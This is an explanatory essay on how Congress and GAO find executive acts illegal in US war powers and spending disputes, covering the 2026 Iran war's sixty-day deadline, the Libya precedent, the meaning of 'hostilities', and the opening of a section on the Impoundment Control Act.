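# Legislative findings of executive illegality in war powers and spending disputes

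## How Congress and the President each judge what is legal

A legislative finding of illegality is a statement by a legislature, one of its chambers or its audit office that an executive act breaks the law. In the United States, Congress and its audit office sometimes make such findings about war or public money, and the President sometimes continues anyway. The Iran war of 2026 shows how little the two branches can agree on. President Donald Trump opened the war on 28 February without authorization from Congress, and in June both chambers voted to direct him to remove American forces from hostilities, but he did not. ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026) reported that a White House official dismissed the vote as having "no significance" and said hostilities had already ended with an April ceasefire. By late July, Associated Press' *House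 again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026) reported, Trump had declared that ceasefire "over" and American airstrikes were continuing.

Both sides claimed the law supported them. Democratic senators accused Trump of violating the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 statute that sets a sixty-day limit on hostilities Congress has not authorized. Trump had written to congressional leaders on 1 May, the day the limit ran out, that the hostilities with Iran had "terminated" (CBS News, *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"*, 2026). Such disputes can last for years because the Constitution divides the powers over war and money between the two branches, and the courts, which settle most disputes about what a statute means, often decline to rule on these.

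### War and money in the Constitution

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, to raise and fund the armed forces, and to control spending. Money may leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". An appropriation is a law that lets the government spend a given sum on a given purpose. *Impoundment Control Act*, from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit and legal-opinion agency, quotes this clause as the root of Congress's "power of the purse". Article II makes the President commander in chief and requires him to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed".

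People have long disagreed about how far the commander in chief may act alone. Ruhl (2026), in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*, contrasts a traditional reading, which defers to Congress, with one that has gained ground since the Korean War and defers broadly to the President. The two sides agree on some points. Senator Adam Schiff, an opponent of the Iran war, acknowledged even in his measure to end it, *To direct the removal of United States Armed Forces from hostilities* (Schiff, 2026), that the President must defend the country and its citizens from attack. The two sides disagree about the President's power to initiate force alone.

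The executive branch has a settled test for when the President may use force without Congress, which Anderson (2026), a former State Department lawyer, describes in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*. The President must reasonably determine that the operation serves sufficiently important national interests, and that its nature, scope and duration will not make it a "war" in the constitutional sense. A war in that sense generally means long and substantial fighting that exposes American troops to serious risk, but the executive deliberately leaves the line vague. It bases the test less on the constitutional text than on history, arguing that presidents have often used force abroad without prior approval, that Congress has mostly let them, and that this practice has become part of the law. Anderson notes that scholars have raised serious questions about this account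 of the past. The argument also has the awkward consequence that a President gains power each time Congress fails to stop him.

In spending disputes, the appropriations clause explicitly forbids spending without an appropriation, but it does not settle whether the President must spend everything Congress has appropriated. GAO holds that he must, unless a law lets him hold the money back, and it treats this as the constitutional premise of the Impoundment Control Act, the 1974 statute that limits executive delay or refusal to spend. Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, has argued that the act is unconstitutional, according to WBHM's *The White House rejects a watchdog finding that it's breaking the law*. An executive accused of breaking a statute can therefore deny that its conduct breaches the statute, as Trump did over Iran, or deny that the statute is valid.

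### Who states the law for each branch

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) in the Justice Department advises the President and the agencies, and its legal advice is authoritative within the executive branch. *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* (2010) describes how the office works. A typical formal opinion begins when an agency sends a question with its own legal analysis. If two agencies disagree, each submits a memorandum and can answer the other's. OLC lawyers draft an opinion, a second deputy reviews it, and the signed opinion becomes a precedent that the office does not lightly depart from. OLC calls its advice "controlling" and adds that it may effectively be the final word on questions that courts are unlikely to reach.

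In *Campaign for Accountability v. United States Department of Justice*, a suit over access to OLC opinions, a federal court traced the office's authority over agencies to Article II, which vests the executive power in one President. OLC did not contest that agencies treat its opinions as binding. A February 2025 executive order went further and made the legal opinions of the President and the Attorney General binding on all executive employees in their official work (White House, 2025). Employees may not present a contrary reading as the position of the United States without permission from either. A budget officer who finds GAO's reading of a spending law more convincing than the Justice Department's must therefore still follow the Justice Department's.

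Opinions differ on how much independence OLC has. The 2010 memorandum instructs its lawyers to give candid advice even when policymakers will dislike it, and to look for lawful alternatives when a plan is unlawful. It also lists among the office's responsibilities "facilitating the work of the Executive Branch and the objectives of the President", which is not a court's role. In Executive Functions' *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran*, Jack Goldsmith, a former head of OLC, called the office's opinions on the use of force "famously promiscuously permissive" and found that they acknowledge only one limit, the "war" threshold described above.

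Much of the legal work happens outside formal opinions. Renan (2017), in *The Law Presidents Make*, found that the formal, court-like process had a brief heyday and that informal advice, spread among many lawyers and mixed with policy, has since become more prominent. Agency lawyers also express their own views. In April 2026 the State Department's Legal Adviser published a statement on how to tell whether an armed conflict has ended, and senators later quoted it against the President. OLC presumes that it should publish its significant opinions but makes exceptions for classified matters and confidential advice, so outsiders may never see the decisive reasoning.

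Congress has no counterpart to OLC. A chamber states its view of the law by voting, a committee by issuing a report, and GAO by issuing decisions, mostly about spending. Individual members speak only for themselves. None of these bodies gives orders to the soldiers or budget officials who carry out the disputed act. Those people work for the President, and the President's lawyers tell them what the law is.

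A court can break the deadlock if it takes the case. On 1 April 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* (2026) declared that the 1978 law requiring presidents to preserve their records for the public is unconstitutional. Seven weeks later, Judge John Bates found the act "likely constitutional" and ordered most White House staff to comply with it for the time being, according to The Standing's *DOJ opinion declares Presidential Records Act unconstitutional* (2026).

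Courts often never resolve disputes over war and spending. Anderson writes that federal courts usually avoid war powers cases on the ground that the dispute is not ripe or is a political question. Goldsmith observes that courts have never set limits on presidential uses of force. Spending law also developed largely outside the courts. According to *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026), a law review article, GAO and executive branch lawyers worked out most of the field's principles, and judges largely confirmed them.

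### From enacted law to a member's letter

Congress can state in many forms that the President is breaking the law, but only an enacted bill or joint resolution has the force of law. A member introduces a bill in either chamber, and a committee then studies it, changes it or takes no action on it. In the House, the Speaker can largely decide which bills come to a vote. In the Senate, it generally takes sixty votes to end debate. Once both chambers have passed the same text, it goes to the President, who may sign or veto it. If he does neither within ten days, it becomes law unless Congress has adjourned. A veto stands unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override it. A joint resolution follows the same path.

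This procedure lets the President veto measures against his own conduct. Thirty-four senators can sustain his veto even if everyone else in Congress thinks he is breaking the law. Special rules for war powers measures let supporters get past some obstacles in committee and on the floor, but they do not affect the veto.

| Form | Who adopts it | Force of law | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted bill or joint resolution | Both chambers, with the President's signature or over a veto | Yes | The War Powers Resolution of 1973, a statute despite its name |
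| Vetoed joint resolution | Both chambers, without enough votes to override | No | The 2019 measure on American involvement in the war in Yemen |
| Concurrent resolution | Both chambers; it does not go to the President | No | The June 2026 vote on Iran |
| Simple resolution | One chamber | No, though it can set that chamber's own rules | A change to Senate procedure |
| Committee report | One committee | No | The 1973 House report explaining the word "hostilities" |
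| GAO decision | GAO, under the Comptroller General | No | The finding that the government unlawfully withheld Head Start preschool funds |
| Letter | Whichever members sign | No | The June 2026 letter from 38 senators on Iran |

A measure's legal effect depends on its content as well as its form. In Schiff's draft, under the heading "Findings", Congress would state that the President failed to end the use of force after sixty days, as the 1973 statute requires. Congress would then direct him to remove the forces. If Congress enacted the draft, only the direction would change the President's duties. The findings would record Congress's reasons and its view of the facts. The June concurrent resolution, in the text that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) passed, has a direction but no findings. Congress told the President to leave the war without explicitly stating that the war was illegal,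 although many who voted for the resolution thought it was.

### The steel seizure case

Judges and executive branch lawyers still argue about the boundary between Congress and the President in terms that come from a 1952 labor dispute. With American troops fighting in Korea, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike, and President Harry Truman feared a shortage of steel for weapons. On 8 April, hours before the strike was to begin, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. No statute gave him that power, and Congress had considered and rejected allowing such seizures five years earlier, while writing a major labor law. Truman reported the seizure to Congress, which took no action. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three against the President in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*,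 after which he returned the mills.

Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but wrote separately, and his opinion has been more influential than the majority's. He wrote that a President's power depends on the attitude of Congress. It is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, openly or by implication, because the President then has his own power plus whatever Congress can delegate. Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the President must rely on his own authority. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the branches may share power and congressional silence can in practice invite the President to act. Power is at "its lowest ebb" when the President acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. He can then win only if the Constitution gives him exclusive power over the matter, and Jackson wanted judges to examine any such claim with caution.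 Jackson placed the steel seizure in this last category because Congress had provided other ways of dealing with strikes.

Much of the argument over Iran is about which of Jackson's categories the war belongs in. The executive relies on a long history of congressional acquiescence, which would put the President at worst in the twilight zone. His opponents point to the 1973 statute and its deadline, which would put him at the lowest ebb. Anderson thinks a resolution without force of law might be able to move him from the first to the second. Withholding money in breach of the Impoundment Control Act seems easier to classify, which may be why Vought attacks the act itself. But Jackson wrote his categories to guide judges on how skeptical to be, so they matter much less when no court will hear the case.

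### Four kinds of force

People who ask whether a legislative finding has any "force" may mean any of four things. A statement is legally binding if it creates or changes someone's legal duty. It is enforceable if some person or body can compel compliance with the duty or penalize a failure to comply. It is evidence of the law if a careful reader should give it weight in working out what the law is, even though it creates no duty. And it exerts political pressure if ignoring it loses the President votes, money or allies.

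A statutory deadline can be binding and still go unenforced, as happened with the War Powers Resolution's sixty-day deadline on 1 May 2026. In his letters that day, Trump did not deny that the deadline was binding, but asserted that there were no hostilities left for it to govern. The Impoundment Control Act allows the head of GAO to sue over withheld money, but the War Powers Resolution has no such provision, and courts avoid war powers disputes.

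On 7 June the 38 senators replied, in a letter published by Senator Kaine's office (2026), that the hostilities had never ended, and they asked Trump to release the OLC opinion behind his claim. The letter was not binding, but it did offer some evidence. The strongest was the 1973 committee report, whose drafters explained that they had chosen "hostilities" as a broader term than "armed conflict", one that could cover a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired. That passage deserves more weight than the senators' own opinion, because its writers were explaining a text they had just drafted and could not have known which President it would be used against.

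Nobody could enforce the binding deadline, but missing it had political consequences. Anderson lists the decision to fight on past it among the reasons a handful of legislators, most of them Republicans, changed sides and gave the measures against the war their first majorities. The missed deadline thus helped to produce the June resolution, which most lawyers think is not binding.

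## What counts as hostilities, and when they end

Because Congress had never defined "hostilities", a term it used in the War Powers Resolution of 1973, Trump could claim in his letters of 1 May 2026 that none remained. Presidents have used this gap in two ways. Some have argued that an operation was too small or too safe to count, and others that the hostilities had already ended. Barack Obama's administration made the most detailed case of the first kind over Libya in 2011. Trump took the second argument further over Iran than earlier presidents had.

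### The text and its clock

Section 2(c) states Congress's view that the Constitution lets the President send forces into hostilities only after a declaration of war, under a specific statute, or in a national emergency created by an attack on the United States, its territories or its armed forces. Corn and Finkelstein (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury Puts Congress and the Constitution to the Test*, read this limit as applying to conflicts of any scale or length once Congress's war powers are involved.

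Executive lawyers found a way around the provision within two years. In April 1975, as North Vietnam's army advanced on the South, President Gerald Ford wanted to send troops to evacuate Americans and some Vietnamese. Antonin Scalia, then head of OLC, acknowledged that section 2(c) "would clearly prevent" the operation. But he concluded that Ford could go ahead on his constitutional authority, which Congress had said in section 8(d)(1) it did not intend to alter. Goldsmith, who recounts the episode in Executive Functions' *Trump's Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy*, treats it as a first, small weakening of the statute.

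The second paragraph of section 8(d) helps the other side. It provides that nothing in the resolution gives the President any authority to use force that he would otherwise lack.

Section 4(a) requires the President to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces abroad in certain circumstances without a declaration of war. Paragraph (1) covers forces sent into hostilities, or into situations where the circumstances clearly indicate "imminent involvement in hostilities". Paragraphs (2) and (3) cover combat-equipped forces that enter another country, and large reinforcements of such forces. Only a report under paragraph (1) starts the 60-day clock, so presidents have a reason to be vague about which paragraph they are using. Trump described his report of 2 March only as "consistent with" the resolution, as presidents had done with many earlier reports. Anderson (2026) points out in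 *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* that Trump gave up that ambiguity on 1 May, when he wrote that "hostilities" had begun on 28 February.

Section 5(b) requires the President to end "any use" of the forces within sixty calendar days of submitting the report, or of the day it was due if that came earlier, so he cannot avoid the deadline by failing to file. Since he has two days to file, the limit in practice is 62 days from the start of the fighting. The deadline takes effect without a vote of Congress. It does not apply if Congress has declared war, authorized the operation or extended the period by law, or if an armed attack on the United States prevents Congress from meeting. The President can also take up to thirty more days to withdraw the troops if he certifies that their safety requires it.

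| Operation | Fighting began | Report | Sixtieth day | Executive's answer to the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | 19 March 2011 | 21 March | 20 May | The American role had become too limited to be hostilities |
| Strikes on alleged drug boats | 2 September 2025 | 4 September | 3 November | The strikes put no American forces at risk |
| Iran | 28 February 2026 | 2 March | 1 May | The ceasefire of 7 April had ended the hostilities |

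Under section 8(d)(2), the sixty days give the President no authority to fight without Congress, though officials and reporters often describe them that way. Whether the first sixty days of a war are lawful depends on the Constitution alone. Corn and Finkelstein call the sixty days a grace period for persuading Congress, and a President who fails to do so still lacks authority, as he did at the start.

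On the day of his letters, Trump also told reporters that every other president had considered the law "totally unconstitutional", CBS News reported. Earlier executive branch legal opinions contradict him. OLC concluded in 1980 that Congress may, as a general matter, put a sixty-day limit on the use of the armed forces, and it took a similar view in 1993 for most circumstances. Brian Finucane and Tess Bridgeman, both former executive branch lawyers, collect these opinions in Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) and consider it significant that Trump left the constitutional objection out of his letters. A President who concedes that the limit is valid has to argue about the meaning of "hostilities" instead.

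Most operations end long before the time limit matters. Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* (2026) draws on a New York University collection of the unclassified reports. Nearly forty of the reports involved actual or imminent hostilities that the President described as a response to a threat, a rescue or the protection of Americans. Thirty of those operations lasted no more than a day or two. The argument about the time limit therefore concerns a small number of long operations, in which a President has the most to lose by stopping.

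### A confrontation or an exchange of fire

The 1973 House Foreign Affairs Committee report that the senators quoted against Trump counted a confrontation without shots as hostilities only if there was "a clear and present danger of armed conflict". It defined "imminent hostilities" more broadly, as a situation with a clear potential for such a confrontation or for fighting. On this reading, the clock can start and keep running without any shots being fired.

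Two years later the State Department's Legal Adviser gave Congress a narrower definition. Hostilities meant that American units were "actively engaged in exchanges of fire with opposing units of hostile forces". Imminent hostilities meant a "serious risk from hostile fire to the safety of United States forces". Later administrations have repeated this definition more than any other.

Suppose American warships close an enemy's ports and turn back every tanker without firing. This is plainly hostilities under the committee's definition but not under the State Department's 1975 definition, because no fire has been exchanged. It may still be *imminent* hostilities if the enemy could shoot at the ships, and the clock covers those too. A President who applies both halves of the 1975 definition therefore has less room than it first seems to give him.

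Finucane and Bridgeman argue that it would be "dubious" to prefer the executive's reading, which came after enactment and from the branch that had tried to veto the law. That seems right about how much weight each reading deserves. But the committee never put its explanation into the law's text, and Finucane and Bridgeman concede that Congress would have been on "much stronger footing" if it had. The passage also represents only one committee of one chamber. (A footnote in the senators' letter attributes it to the conference report, which negotiators from both chambers wrote and which would count for more.) A committee's explanation can show what a word was meant to cover, but a government lawyer can still argue that Congress enacted the word without the explanation.

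Presidents of both parties have interpreted "hostilities" narrowly. Ronald Reagan's administration appeared to deny that Marines in Lebanon had entered hostilities even after hostile fire killed some of them in August 1983, and Congress then passed a law declaring that the War Powers Resolution's 60-day clock had started. Bill Clinton's administration argued that fighting in Somalia in 1993 did not count as hostilities because it was not "sustained".

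### Libya in 2011

In February 2011 Libyans rose against Muammar Gaddafi, and his forces tried to crush them. On 17 March the United Nations Security Council authorized member states to use force to protect civilians and to enforce a no-fly zone. American, French and British forces began attacking two days later, and Obama reported to Congress on 21 March. By early April NATO had taken command. American aircraft no longer led the bombing, but American forces kept supplying intelligence, refuelling, and search and rescue, and kept attacking air defences. From late April they also fired missiles from Predator drones.

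OLC's opinion on Libya, published on 1 April, concluded that the President had the constitutional power to begin the operation under the executive's usual test of national interest and limited scale. It did not decide whether the bombing could continue past sixty days.

The deadline passed on 20 May. Obama wrote to congressional leaders that day to say he would welcome a resolution of support, but he did not withdraw or claim the thirty-day extension. On 3 June the House voted 268 to 145 for a resolution from Speaker John Boehner, which stated that Obama had not given a compelling rationale for the operation and demanded information within fourteen days. The House also voted 265 to 148 against a proposal from Dennis Kucinich, an antiwar Democrat, to direct the removal of American forces.

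The White House replied on 15 June with a report on the Libyan campaign that made a new legal claim, that American operations were distinct from the kind of "hostilities" covered by the sixty-day limit. Two days later The New York Times reported that Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's general counsel, and Caroline Krass, the acting head of OLC and signer of the April opinion, had told the White House that the American role did amount to hostilities. The White House counsel, Robert Bauer, and the State Department's Legal Adviser, Harold Koh, thought it did not, and Obama agreed with them.

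This was an unusual way to settle a legal question. A President can overrule OLC but rarely does, and here the White House gathered opinions from several lawyers instead of asking OLC for a formal ruling. The episode should discourage anyone who hopes that executive lawyers will enforce the statute when Congress cannot, because the President went ahead even though OLC, whose advice binds the agencies, thought the deadline applied.

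In two more votes on 24 June, the House refused to authorize the operation, by 295 to 123, and then refused to restrict its funding, by 238 to 180. Under section 5(b) an operation must end unless Congress authorizes it, so the first vote is the relevant one, though the President could take the second as consent.

Koh defended the administration before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 28 June. He did not challenge the constitutionality of the resolution. He called "hostilities" an "ambiguous standard" on which Congress had "no fixed view", and he argued that the authors of the law had mainly been thinking of major ground wars like Vietnam. American operations in Libya fell outside the word, he testified, because of four limits in combination:

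- **Mission.** American forces played a supporting role in a NATO operation that carried out a Security Council resolution.
- **Exposure of American forces.** There were no ground troops, and Libya posed no effective threat to the aircraft.
- **Risk of escalation.** This too was low, largely because there were no ground troops.
- **Military means.** American strikes were confined to suppressing air defences as needed and to limited Predator attacks.

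The committee was not persuaded. By 14 votes to 5, it approved a measure that would have authorized the operation but also declared that American activities since 4 April "constitute hostilities within the meaning of the War Powers Resolution". The senators listed the activities in terms close to those in Obama's letter of 20 May, which left little room for dispute about the facts. The list included "non-kinetic" logistical support and search and rescue, which were closely related to the refuelling and intelligence work. The full Senate never voted on the measure, so it remained one committee's reading of the law. That reading came later than the House committee's of 1973 and was less disinterested. NATO ended the campaign on 31 October, more than five months after the deadline.

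### Testing the four limits

Koh's limits have outlived the Libyan war because government lawyers can reuse them. Each one gives trouble when the facts change.

**Mission** is the easiest to manipulate, because the President describes it. Neither section 4(a)(1) nor section 5(b) depends on an operation's purpose or who commands it. Axios' *Pentagon calls timeout on War Powers* (2026) recalled Boehner's practical objection in 2011 that Americans were "part of an effort to drop bombs on Qaddafi's compounds". In May 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth described Project Freedom, an operation to help merchant ships through the Strait of Hormuz, as temporary, defensive and separate from the war on Iran. But it involved 15,000 service members, and Iranian forces reportedly attacked Americans more than ten times in its first two days.

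The hardest case for **exposure** as a test is a campaign in which the attacker cannot be hurt. On 2 September 2025 American forces began destroying boats in the Caribbean, and later in the eastern Pacific, that the administration accused of carrying drugs. Around the sixtieth day, The Washington Post reported that T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of OLC, had told members of Congress that the strikes did not require their approval under the resolution. An unnamed senior official told the newspaper that the law applies to placing American service members "in harm's way", and that drones carried out most of the strikes, launched from ships too far away for the boats' crews to endanger anyone. On that reading, the President could kill any number of people for any length of time without starting the resolution's clock, as long as they could not endanger American forces.

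The statute's wording gives this reading some support. Congress wrote of "introducing" armed forces "into" hostilities, which suggests sending people somewhere dangerous, and it had American losses in Vietnam much in mind. But section 5(b) tells the President to end "any use" of the forces and does not mention risk. Finucane and Bridgeman also point out that the administration reported the first boat strike, in September, to Congress. Only the duty to report hostilities in section 4(a) fitted that strike, which involved no deployment to a foreign country and no reinforcement. If it was hostilities, the same kind of strike in November was too. The official's argument goes well beyond Koh's, because it treats safety for Americans as sufficient by itself. Koh relied on four limits together, including a NATO command and a UN mandate that the boat strikes lacked.

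**Risk of escalation** has to be forecast, and the officials who forecast it want to continue the operation. Low risk is also most plausible against an enemy too weak to respond, so the limit would give the weakest targets the least protection under the statute. Reassuring assessments can also be short-lived. On 5 May 2026 General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described Iran's attacks since the ceasefire as below the threshold of restarting major combat. Five weeks later the United States was bombing Iran again, and Iran was striking at Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan, according to AP's *US launches new strikes on Iran* (2026).

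**Military means** makes the answer depend on how intense the fighting is. The statute sets no threshold of intensity. One is appealing, because few people would say that a single warning shot must start a sixty-day clock, but a President who applies the threshold to himself can prolong a war by slowing it down. Goldsmith notes that this part of the Libya argument could help Trump. After the ceasefire nominally took hold on 7 April, American operations against Iran were much less intense than the bombing of Libya that Obama had said did not amount to hostilities.

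But taken together, Koh's limits do not easily excuse the operations against Iran after the ceasefire. The United States ran them itself, not under NATO command. In early May it had more than 15,000 troops, 200 aircraft and 20 warships enforcing the blockade, within range of an enemy that was still shooting. Anderson thinks the scale of the earlier bombing and the continuing blockade make the Libyan argument hard to use. Trump's main argument was that the war had stopped.

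### Treating each clash as a separate conflict

A clock that starts with hostilities presumably stops when they end. Otherwise a clash in 1988 would leave a President with no time in 2026. But presidents have used this sensible point to treat one long conflict as several short ones.

Reagan's administration began the practice. In 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, the United States put Kuwaiti oil tankers under the American flag and escorted them through the Persian Gulf. American and Iranian forces fought repeatedly over at least ten months in what became known as the Tanker War. Reagan sent Congress reports on individual clashes and often added that he considered the matter closed. Counted separately, no clash came near the sixty-day limit. Finucane calls this "salami slicing".

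When Iran sued the United States in the International Court of Justice over American attacks on its oil platforms, American lawyers argued that the court should judge whether the response was proportionate to Iran's whole "recurring pattern of attacks", and not only to the most recent one. For Congress's purposes, the United States had treated the same events as a series of closed incidents.

In 2014 Obama's administration also reported its first strikes on the Islamic State, the jihadist group that had seized much of Iraq and Syria, separately. Finucane and Bridgeman accept that the early reports were a good-faith effort to describe separate operations, such as an airdrop to people besieged on Mount Sinjar and strikes to protect the Mosul Dam. By August and September the reports were arriving almost weekly, and the strikes had become a campaign. The administration then relied instead on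 the 2001 statute authorizing force after the September 11 attacks. Joe Biden's administration again used separate reports between October 2023 and January 2024, for strikes on Iranian-backed militias in Iraq and Syria that were attacking American troops.

According to Anderson, earlier administrations generally reserved the argument for actions they could plausibly describe as independent of one another, with no clear expectation of more fighting, and they filed a report each time. The text supports something like the first of these limits. If the clock covers situations where hostilities are imminent, it should keep running through a lull in which both sides expect to resume fighting. The Tanker War fails this test because American warships stayed in the Gulf to escort tankers that Iran was likely to attack. The later part of the 2014 campaign also fails it.

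### The ceasefire of April 2026

Trump ordered a two-week ceasefire with Iran on 7 April and then extended it. By early May the war had killed 13 American service members and thousands of people in Iran. On 30 April Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that, as he understood the law, the clock "pauses or stops in a ceasefire". The next day Trump wrote that the hostilities had "terminated", citing the absence of any exchange of fire since 7 April.

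The ceasefire came 36 days after the report of 2 March. If it only paused the 60-day clock, Trump would have had 24 days left when the fighting resumed, but if it ended the hostilities, he could claim a new 60 days. In his letters, Trump took the second position, which gave him more time. Semafor's *Trump seeks to deflate Iran authorization push* (2026) reported at once that the administration planned to reset the clock if the conflict resumed.

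Both versions fit the facts poorly. The United States began a naval blockade of Iran's ports on 13 April. Six days later the destroyer USS *Spruance* fired its five-inch gun into the engine room of an Iranian ship, the *Touska*, and Marines descended from helicopters to seize it. American forces held the crew until 3 May, by which time the Navy had turned back 45 commercial vessels. Project Freedom began on 4 May, three days after the letters, and that day American forces shot down Iranian drones and cruise missiles and destroyed six speedboats. Trump suspended the project on 6 May at the request of diplomats, but some exchanges of fire continued.

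Trump did not mention the blockade in his letters, and nobody had to decide whether the *Touska* had fired back. During the Civil War, the Supreme Court treated a blockade as proof of a state of war in the *Prize Cases*, and OLC called a blockade "a belligerent act" during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. Democratic Senator Tim Kaine said that a ceasefire "means bombs aren't dropping", but that a military blockade is still hostility.

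Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* (2026) summarizes a session in late May at which Finucane noted that the administration had not published its exact interpretation. He suggested it might argue that a blockade rests on the threat of force more than on its use, or that forces who only return fire have not been "introduced" into hostilities. The second argument comes from a 1980 OLC opinion, and Biden's administration relied on it when fighting the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. Finucane found neither argument persuasive. A blockade works only if captains believe the Navy will shoot, and the Navy did fire on 19 April.

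Goldsmith and the statute's stronger defenders agree that Trump was wrong but differ over how wrong, and why. Goldsmith calls the argument "wrong but not crazy" because it combines two things earlier presidents had done, discounting low-intensity fighting and splitting a conflict into parts. A real peace agreement followed by withdrawal would have stopped the clock, and he thinks some ceasefires might have too. This ceasefire did not, because American troops remained in a situation where hostilities were clearly imminent. The blockade and boardings continued, Iran went on using and threatening force, the American presence grew, and Trump threatened to destroy every power plant and bridge in Iran. Goldsmith also notes that Trump had not filed the separate reports that previous presidents used to distinguish one conflict from the next.

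Finucane and Bridgeman reach the same result and find Trump's theory even less convincing than his predecessors', but they give past practice much less credit than Goldsmith does. He sees precedents that a government lawyer could cite, while they see the executive branch repeatedly excusing itself from a law it had opposed. This is the main disagreement, and it matters beyond Iran. If unchallenged practice can change the meaning of a statute as well as the President's constitutional powers, Libya and the Tanker War strengthened Trump's argument; otherwise, they were only earlier violations.

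The 38 senators went furthest. In a letter of 7 June, also published by Senator Kelly's office (2026), they wrote that the clock "does not have a pause button". They cited statements by the executive's officials. The commander of American forces in the region had testified on 14 May that an armed conflict with Iran still existed because of the blockade. The State Department's Legal Adviser had written in April that peace talks or a ceasefire do not end a conflict while a party is planning or threatening further attacks. These statements concern armed conflict under international law, but "hostilities" in the 1973 statute was meant to be the broader term, so if the armed conflict still existed, hostilities did too.

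The senators' position is too strict as a general rule, since some ceasefires last, but it was right about this one. The best reading of the text is that hostilities end when fighting has stopped and its return is no longer imminent. By that standard, hostilities were still under way when the clock ran out on 1 May.

OLC does not appear to have released the kind of opinion on the ceasefire that the senators asked to see. The public has the legal conclusion from a President's letter, but lawyers outside the government have had to guess at the argument for it.

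Goldsmith and Anderson think Defense One's *Why the War Powers Resolution deadline doesn't actually constrain presidents* (2026) goes too far in calling the sixty-day deadline "toothless", because an administration that has made very broad claims of presidential power chose not to declare it void and instead wrote to Congress claiming compliance. Goldsmith suspects the administration feared how Congress would react otherwise.

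### A second clock

The ceasefire kept breaking down. The June airstrikes came less than six weeks after Trump declared the hostilities over. On 17 June he signed a memorandum of understanding with Iran. On 23 June the Senate joined the House in directing him to withdraw, the first time both chambers had done so since 1973 (Zengerle 2026, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*). On 7 July Trump ordered new strikes, accusing Iran of breaking the memorandum by firing on merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz.

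This time Trump filed a report, in a letter dated 10 July. The administration believed the letter opened a new sixty-day window, according to *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (Zengerle, 2026). Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026) reported that the notice called the strikes "defensive" and "limited" but left room for open-ended operations. Trump also declared the ceasefire over on 10 July, and on 13 July he announced that the blockade was back.

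The argument that a new war had begun was stronger in July than it would have been in May, because there was now a signed agreement, an accusation that Iran had broken it, and a formal report to mark the start. A lawyer who accepted the Tanker War precedent could base a case on those facts. But the enemy, the strait and the dispute were the same, and the agreement had lasted less than three weeks. "The president can't just wish away months of war", a senior Democratic aide told Zengerle. Katherine Yon Ebright, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, had predicted the move in April. She told CBS News that nothing in the text or design of the resolution provides for a reset.

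The June strikes also fit the theory badly. If every return to fighting begins a new conflict, the attacks of 10 and 11 June should have had their own report and their own clock, which would have ended around 11 August. If they were part of the war that began in February, that war had not ended on 7 April. Under Hegseth's alternative, the clock paused, and if it restarted on 7 July, it would have expired on 31 July.

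Even by the administration's account, the new window closed on 7 or 8 September. Congress had not authorized the war by then, and Trump did not end it. On 24 September the Senate voted 50 to 49 to reject a House-passed resolution to stop the war until Congress approved it (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers*). In October the United States reduced its troops in the region while indirect talks continued, according to CBS News' *Iran War Updates*. Another resolution failed in the Senate on 19 November, 51 to 48.

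By then 23 Americans had died, according to *270 days, 23 U.S. dead, 2 carriers* (2026) in The Delaware Dispatch, a local outlet that compiles wire reports. On 24 November Iran's army claimed to have destroyed two American drones near the strait. The same day, *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* (Anderson, 2026) described the administration as still pursuing the war. On 25 November the US virtual embassy for Iran told Americans to leave the country immediately because hostilities could escalate rapidly.

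## What counts as impoundment: the GAO findings of 2020, 2025 and 2026

Congress left "hostilities" undefined in 1973, but it defined its terms more carefully a year later in the Impoundment Control Act (ICA). The Act divides executive withholding into two kinds, sets conditions for each, and requires the Comptroller General to tell Congress when a President withholds money without reporting it. Most disputes since then have been about borderline cases. GAO has found violations over military aid to Ukraine and grants to museums, and it has cleared the executive in several outwardly similar cases.

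### Deferrals, rescissions and ordinary delay

GAO defines an impoundment as any action or inaction by which the President or another executive official delays or withholds funding that Congress has enacted. Inaction counts because an official can stop a program by never signing the awards. GAO usually looks at obligations, which are legal commitments to pay, such as signed contracts or grant agreements. Most appropriations last for a fixed period, after which the agency can make no new commitments with the money.

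A *deferral* withholds money temporarily. The President must send Congress a "special message" stating the amount and the reason. The act allows only three reasons: providing for contingencies, making savings through changed requirements or greater efficiency, or following a law that specifically allows the delay. Opposition to the program is not a permitted reason. A deferral cannot extend past the end of the fiscal year on 30 September.

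A *rescission* permanently cancels the money, and only Congress can enact one. The President may propose one for any reason, including that he dislikes the program, and may then withhold the money for 45 calendar days of continuous congressional session. The count excludes days when either chamber is adjourned for more than three days. If Congress has not completed a rescission bill when the period ends, the President must release the money, so Congress can reject a proposal by not acting on it.

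Trump used this procedure in 2025, proposing rescissions from 22 accounts on 3 June and signing the resulting bill on 24 July. It was the first time since 1992 that a President had secured a rescission bill through the ICA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025).

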